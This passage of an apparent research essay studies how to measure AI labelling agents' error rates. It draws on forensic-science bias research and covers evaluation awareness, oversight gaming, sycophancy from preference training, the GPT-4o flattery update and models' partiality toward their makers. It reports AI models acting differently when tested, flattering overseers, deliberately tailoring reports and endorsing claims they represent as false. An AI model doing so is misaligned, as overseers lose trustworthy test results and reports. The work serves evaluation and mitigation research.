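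The 4,392 analyses are also less informative than 4,392 independent ones would be, because each agent used its earlier results to choose its next analyses. The mathematical guarantee for the estimate assumes independent draws, so the team would do better to run many separate agents for a few rounds each than a few agents for a long time.

### When the model recognises the test

Repeating an analysis can reveal that a result is unusual, but measuring how often an agent is wrong requires cases with known answers. Houston's tests worked because examiners rarely recognised them. Current models are fairly good at recognising when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

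*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked questions to find out whether the models could tell them apart. Each model's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

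These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they think about tests during ordinary work. The scores also depend partly on which records are used. Models judged real conversations written by Claude to be more natural than those written by other models, so a careless mix of records could change which model seemed most aware.

Developers report signs that models recognise tests without being prompted to. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates but didn't always express this. A reviewer who searches the model's written reasoning for the word "test" will therefore miss some cases.

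OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The company cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. In separate research, OpenAI notes that metagaming isn't harmful in itself and may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning as training continues.

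How much awareness changes behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes a study which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But awareness has already made some evaluations unusable. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it decided not to publish full results from one set of staged scenarios, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown many clear signs of recognising them. The 2026 paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for a similar reason.

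An agent's measured error rate can be badly wrong even if the agent recognises only some of its tests. Suppose it mislabels 10% of ordinary conversations but only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, its measured error rate will be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%, about half its rate in ordinary conversations.

The medication team has an advantage over evaluators who stage whole scenarios, because it only has to hide from its agent which conversations have known answers. The agent may well realise that labelling conversations is part of an evaluation, just as Houston's examiners knew that the laboratory tested them. The team can take real conversations, have pharmacists label them, and mix 20 in with the 400. It shouldn't write new ones, because invented patients may give away the test, as neat handwriting on a police form can.

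The team can then repeat its test for leaks, this time asking a fresh instance to guess which conversations are planted. Even if the instance can't tell, 20 correct labels are too few to rule out an error rate of 14%. The team would need about 300 correct labels without an error to lower that limit to 1%, so it should keep planting conversations in later jobs and combine the results.

This approach works only when suitable real cases exist. A company that wants to know how an agent would behave in a rare emergency may have no real examples to plant. It then has to stage one, and the model may recognise that it is staged.

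## When pleasing the overseer is rewarded

Hidden test cases can show that an agent is too lenient, but not why. If its training rewarded answers that people liked, it may lean toward good news even when nobody has stated a hope, so hiding the overseer's hopes from it would not remove the bias. Many forensic examiners have similar incentives, which weakens this otherwise serious objection to borrowing from forensic science.

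### Experts who thought they were on a side

In American courts, prosecutors and defence lawyers often hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, describes a study of 23 trials in Texas in which the prosecution's experts gave much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's. This difference suggests allegiance, but trial records can't show that being hired caused it, because lawyers look for experts who will support them and experts also choose sides. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were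 more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

The psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues took this choice away from both lawyers and experts. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived them about who was paying. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts received free training in two standard risk assessments and agreed to score real cases a few weeks later. When they returned, a retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He talked to them for about 15 minutes, slanting what he said towards that side, and then left. Each expert earned $400, and the lawyer hinted at more paid work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting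 Sexual Crime*.

One of the two instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse. The other, the Static-99R, mostly adds up facts such as age and past convictions. On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defense's, on a scale that runs to 40. Short reports statistically significant differences of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. At 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time. Differences on the Static-99R ran from 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations and were not statistically significant. Short counts 99 participants instead of 108, probably because the analysis left some out, and four had guessed that the job was fake.

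The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Marcus Boccaccini, one of the researchers, says this should happen less than 3% of the time. Comparing 29% with 3% makes allegiance look stronger than it was. A three-point gap between the groups' averages, with effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85, implies that scores within each group had a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 points. With that spread, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher in about 12% to 22% of pairs even if the lawyer had influenced nobody.

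It is also unclear which part of the deception worked. The experts heard a slanted talk, joined a side and saw a chance of future income, so the experiment combined misleading context with an incentive. Their fee didn't depend on their scores. Afterwards, experts tended to think that people unlike themselves were vulnerable to bias. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not everyone showed biased scoring. But no expert scored the files for both sides, so we can't tell from the experiment whose scores were biased.

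Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people with training in credibility assessment to evaluate a child's allegation of abuse on behalf of the defence, the child's side or the court. The three groups rated the allegation about equally credible. But those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the child's side, a sign of allegiance that the ratings alone would not have shown. Half of the participants used a method from intelligence analysis, comparing the evidence with several hypotheses in a grid, but this made no significant difference.

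### Laboratories independent of the police

Many American crime laboratories belong to a police force. In 2009, the National Research Council recommended removing public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. The police chief would then no longer set an examiner's budget or decide promotions, and the defence could ask for tests on the same terms as the prosecution.

Police forces and smaller laboratories have practical reasons to object to separating laboratories from the police. A separate laboratory needs its own building, computers, evidence store and administrators, which the police may now provide at little extra cost. It may also lose quick access to crime scenes, police databases and the detective who knows what surface a fingerprint came from. A case manager can handle the detective's questions, but the laboratory would still need a legal right to the databases and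 the evidence.

Moving a laboratory out of police control also doesn't determine who rewards it. Big Think reports that some American laboratories are paid when their findings lead to guilty verdicts. A private laboratory paid that way would have a stronger incentive to please the prosecution than a police laboratory with a fixed budget. Houston's laboratory is independent of the police, but it also uses case managers and hidden tests, so we can't tell from its record how much independence contributes.

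Some examiners may knowingly favor one side. Dror cites an analysis suggesting that firearms examiners deliberately avoid reporting that a bullet did not come from a suspect's gun. He also describes "noble cause corruption", in which people break the rules because they are sure they are serving justice. Hiding a confession from examiners wouldn't stop anyone who already assumes the police have the right suspect.

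### How approval becomes a reward

Human experts get only vague feedback on what pleases people. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025) note in *A Forensic Science-Based Model* that forensic evaluators may work for years without corrective feedback. A lawyer unhappy with a report may simply never call again. A model in training, by contrast, gets a score for each answer, which can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit.

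Developers usually assume that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends on the gap between their rewards, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)]

Suppose two answers are equally good except that A agrees with the user, and raters choose A 55% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training doesn't aim to reproduce that 55%. It moves the model toward the higher reward, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. If training fully achieves this aim, the odds that the model gives answer A rather than B become

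new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a model that agreed with the user half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards.

There is evidence that raters have such a preference. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, often preferred well-written sycophantic answers (recounted in Yang, Zehr and colleagues, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). Cheng, Yu and colleagues looked for subtler flattery in the datasets that developers use for this training (*ELEPHANT*, 2026). Across 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings and 58% were indirect, compared with 33% and 54% of the rejected answers. These gaps are small, and raters may have chosen the answers for other reasons, but the formula shows why small gaps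 matter.

When giving general advice, the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested accepted the user's premise 28 percentage points more often than people did. Raters' preferences don't seem to explain this, since raters did not detectably prefer answers that accepted the premise. An agent behaves the same way if it is told "Confirm that the remaining failures are minor" and assumes that they are.

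### Where else the habit could come from

Yang and colleagues argue that developers have been too quick to blame raters. They tested three small open models whose makers had published a copy after each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that raters prefer. In one of the three tests, users described themselves and their beliefs, then asked which of two opinions the model supported. This table gives the percentage of answers that matched the user's view.

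| Model | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo's largest rise in the table came in its last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check and so involves no human approval. But preference training raised Tülu's score by 7 points. These are also small models with public recipes, so the result may not hold for a company that trains on feedback from its own users.

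*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that counting changed answers can mislead, because the count depends on both how much an opinion shifts a model and how confident the model was at first. Suppose a user's objection lowers the log odds of the right answer by 2 in two models. The one that starts at 1 (73% sure) ends at −1 and changes its answer, while the one that starts at 3 (95% sure) ends at 1 and keeps it. Later training mostly makes models more confident in their initial answers, so it can reduce the number of changed answers without making models much less open to influence.

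The objection therefore needs rewording, because a model could learn to please its overseer from example answers as well as from rewards. Developers often take these answers from existing models that already flatter people, which makes them more likely to teach the habit. If a model learned it partly this way, better raters would fix only part of the problem.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI has described a case in which approval probably did play a part. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

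OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. An update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. This early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

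The review before release also relied on users' approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and OpenAI released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Users' approval had already helped train the model, so it was not an independent check on whether the training had worked. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the user statistics look good.

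### Models and the companies that made them

The company that makes a model is also one of its overseers, even when it doesn't appear in the conversation. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Model judges scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story, without being told which model had written the answer.

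The researchers adjusted for the fact that some companies' scandals are worse than others' and some models are more favourable to all companies. Suppose favourability runs from 0 to 1, and company A's models give 0.50 to stories about A and 0.40 to stories about other companies. If other companies' models give 0.45 and 0.40 to the same stories, 0.05 of the 0.10 gap comes from the stories themselves and the other 0.05 is partiality.

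Estimated partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no sign of it. On the judges' original five-point scale, the effect is roughly 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. A reader of one answer would not notice a difference that small, but it could still matter across millions of conversations.

Finke and Casper can't say where the partiality comes from. A company might train a model to be partial on purpose, or do it by accident if the training text includes a lot of its employees' favourable writing about the company. A model might also come to protect its maker's reputation without being taught to. The newest models from the four companies were the least partial, which could be due to real progress, chance or the models recognising that they were being tested.

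If the medication team's chatbot and its labelling agent come from the same company, the case manager should remove the company's name as well as the chatbot's version. The team can check whether the name affects the labels by having the agent label the same conversations with the company's name, a competitor's name and no name.

### Three causes and what can reach them

The agent could report too few failures for three reasons. The team's hopes could change how the agent reads a borderline conversation, much as knowing about a confession might change how an examiner sees a fingerprint. The agent could have learned a habit of agreeing that applies even when nobody says what they hope for. Or it could work out what the team wants and deliberately report that instead of what it found.

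| Procedure | Absorbed context | Learned habit | Deliberate tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the expectation | Removes the cause | Removes the trigger but not the habit | Works only if the agent can't guess what the team wants |
| Judge the evidence first | Protects the first label | The first label may already be too lenient | Makes later changes visible, but the agent can tailor the first label |
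| Use a blinded second judge | Works well | Works only if the judge lacks the same habit | Works only if the judge has no similar aim |
| Plant cases with known answers | Measures the errors | Measures the errors | Fails if the agent spots them |
| Change what training rewards | Helps if training covers similar cues | Can weaken the habit | Can remove the reason, or teach better concealment |

It is hard to tell these causes apart by reading a model's own explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which a suggested answer changed models' conclusions, though their written reasoning never mentioned it. The models might have left out the suggestion because they hadn't registered its influence or because they were hiding it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that the second case occurs, with a model endorsing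 a user's claim that it represents as false. Christian and Mazor found that models followed a blinded copy more readily when it favoured the user, which also suggests that absorbed context is not the whole explanation.

If, in the medication team's own tests, the agent flags 4 of the 40 borderline conversations under the hopeful brief and 20 under the neutral one, withholding the team's hopes clearly helps. But if pharmacists consider 28 of the 40 to be failures, the neutral agent still misses at least eight. Blinding won't reveal those misses, because the habit is present under both briefs.

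Those misses might come from a high threshold for calling anything a failure, not from a wish to please the overseer. The team could test this by changing the apparent purpose of the task without saying what result it hopes for. In one brief, the labels would measure how safe a chatbot is, so finding few failures would be good news. In the other, they would provide examples for training a safety filter, so finding many would be useful. The policy and the conversations would stay the same. An agent with a high threshold should miss the same failures both times, while one that tries to please its overseer should flag more when the labels are for the filter.

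### Blinding the people who rate answers

Blinding raters during training could weaken a model's habit of telling overseers what they expect. Suppose a user writes, "I think the fix worked. Do these results support that?" A rater who sees the first sentence may prefer the answer that agrees with it. The developer could delete that sentence before showing the rater the results and two answers. Agreement would then earn a higher rating only when the results supported it.

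The answers would also need editing, since "You're right that the fix worked" reveals the user's opinion. Raters would still have their own opinions, and a model could learn to please the raters instead of the user. This kind of blinding can't work with thumbs-up buttons, because the person clicking is the user whose opinion the model has just praised. It also wouldn't remove habits that models pick up from example answers, so developers would have to check for those separately.

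*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model how suggestible its evaluator is and varies the reward to match. The model checks a user's answers to one-digit sums. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 point, while endorsing one earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator is. The model should learn to associate flattery with suggestible evaluators, so that describing the evaluator as completely strict after training makes it honest. But this would also teach the model to adapt to its evaluator, which is worrying if it can tell when the description is false.

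### Rewarding the same answer either way

Consistency training, a more developed approach, uses the counterfactual pair to train the model instead of testing it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain multiple-choice question, then trained it to give the same response when the user said they liked a particular wrong answer. A second version trained the model to match its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the question, instead of its words.

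Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally in four open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a clear loss of general knowledge. But training the smallest model to produce the activations from the plain question by itself raised the share of answers that resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to only 64%. Copying those activations in raised it to 86%.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a newer variant. A teacher copy of the model sees the plain question, while a student copy sees the same question with the user's wrong suggestion added. The student learns from its own attempts, guided by the teacher. The reported benefits came with little loss of ability.

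Consistency training teaches a model to repeat the answer it gives without the cue, even if that answer is wrong. If the agent misses eight failures under the neutral brief, this training will teach it to miss the same eight under every brief. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistently unsafe, and they removed such cases from their training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is about this danger. To illustrate how the effects of narrow training can spread, it also uses the example of a model that practised confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic problems and learned to confirm wrong answers as well.

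Training against agreement can also go too far. Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to validate users only when people would. On general advice, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did before training, and 12 points less often than people did afterwards. Similar training to stop the model accepting users' premises without question had no effect, and it still did so about 30 points more often than people. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that making models resist unsupported pressure often makes them resist real evidence too. The two behaviours seem to use overlapping parts of the network, although they are easier to separate in some models and tasks than in others.

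One precaution is to include users who are right, so that a model can't succeed by always disagreeing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* did this by rewarding its models both for correcting a false opinion and for accepting a true one. For the medication agent, a developer would need pairs in which adding the team's hopes should leave every label unchanged, and pairs in which changing the policy on hedged answers should change the labels it covers.

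### Incentives the team controls

Most teams can't retrain the model they use, but they still reward some results over others. Suppose the medication team tries five prompts for its agent and keeps the one whose report it finds most convincing. If the prompts are equally good and their failure rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the lowest of the five will be about 2.3 points below the average. A team that tends to find good news convincing will get that bias even if the model doesn't flatter it. Over several projects, the team may also drop models that report bad news, as a lawyer drops an expert whose findings don't help the case.

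The equivalent of an independent laboratory would be a group outside the release team that chooses the agent, pays for it and judges it by its accuracy on planted cases. The same objections about cost and access apply. A small company may not have such a group, and an outside evaluator would need the conversations, the policy and permission to read patients' questions. If the company can't afford an independent group, the release team can at least choose its model and prompt by their accuracy on conversations that pharmacists have labelled.
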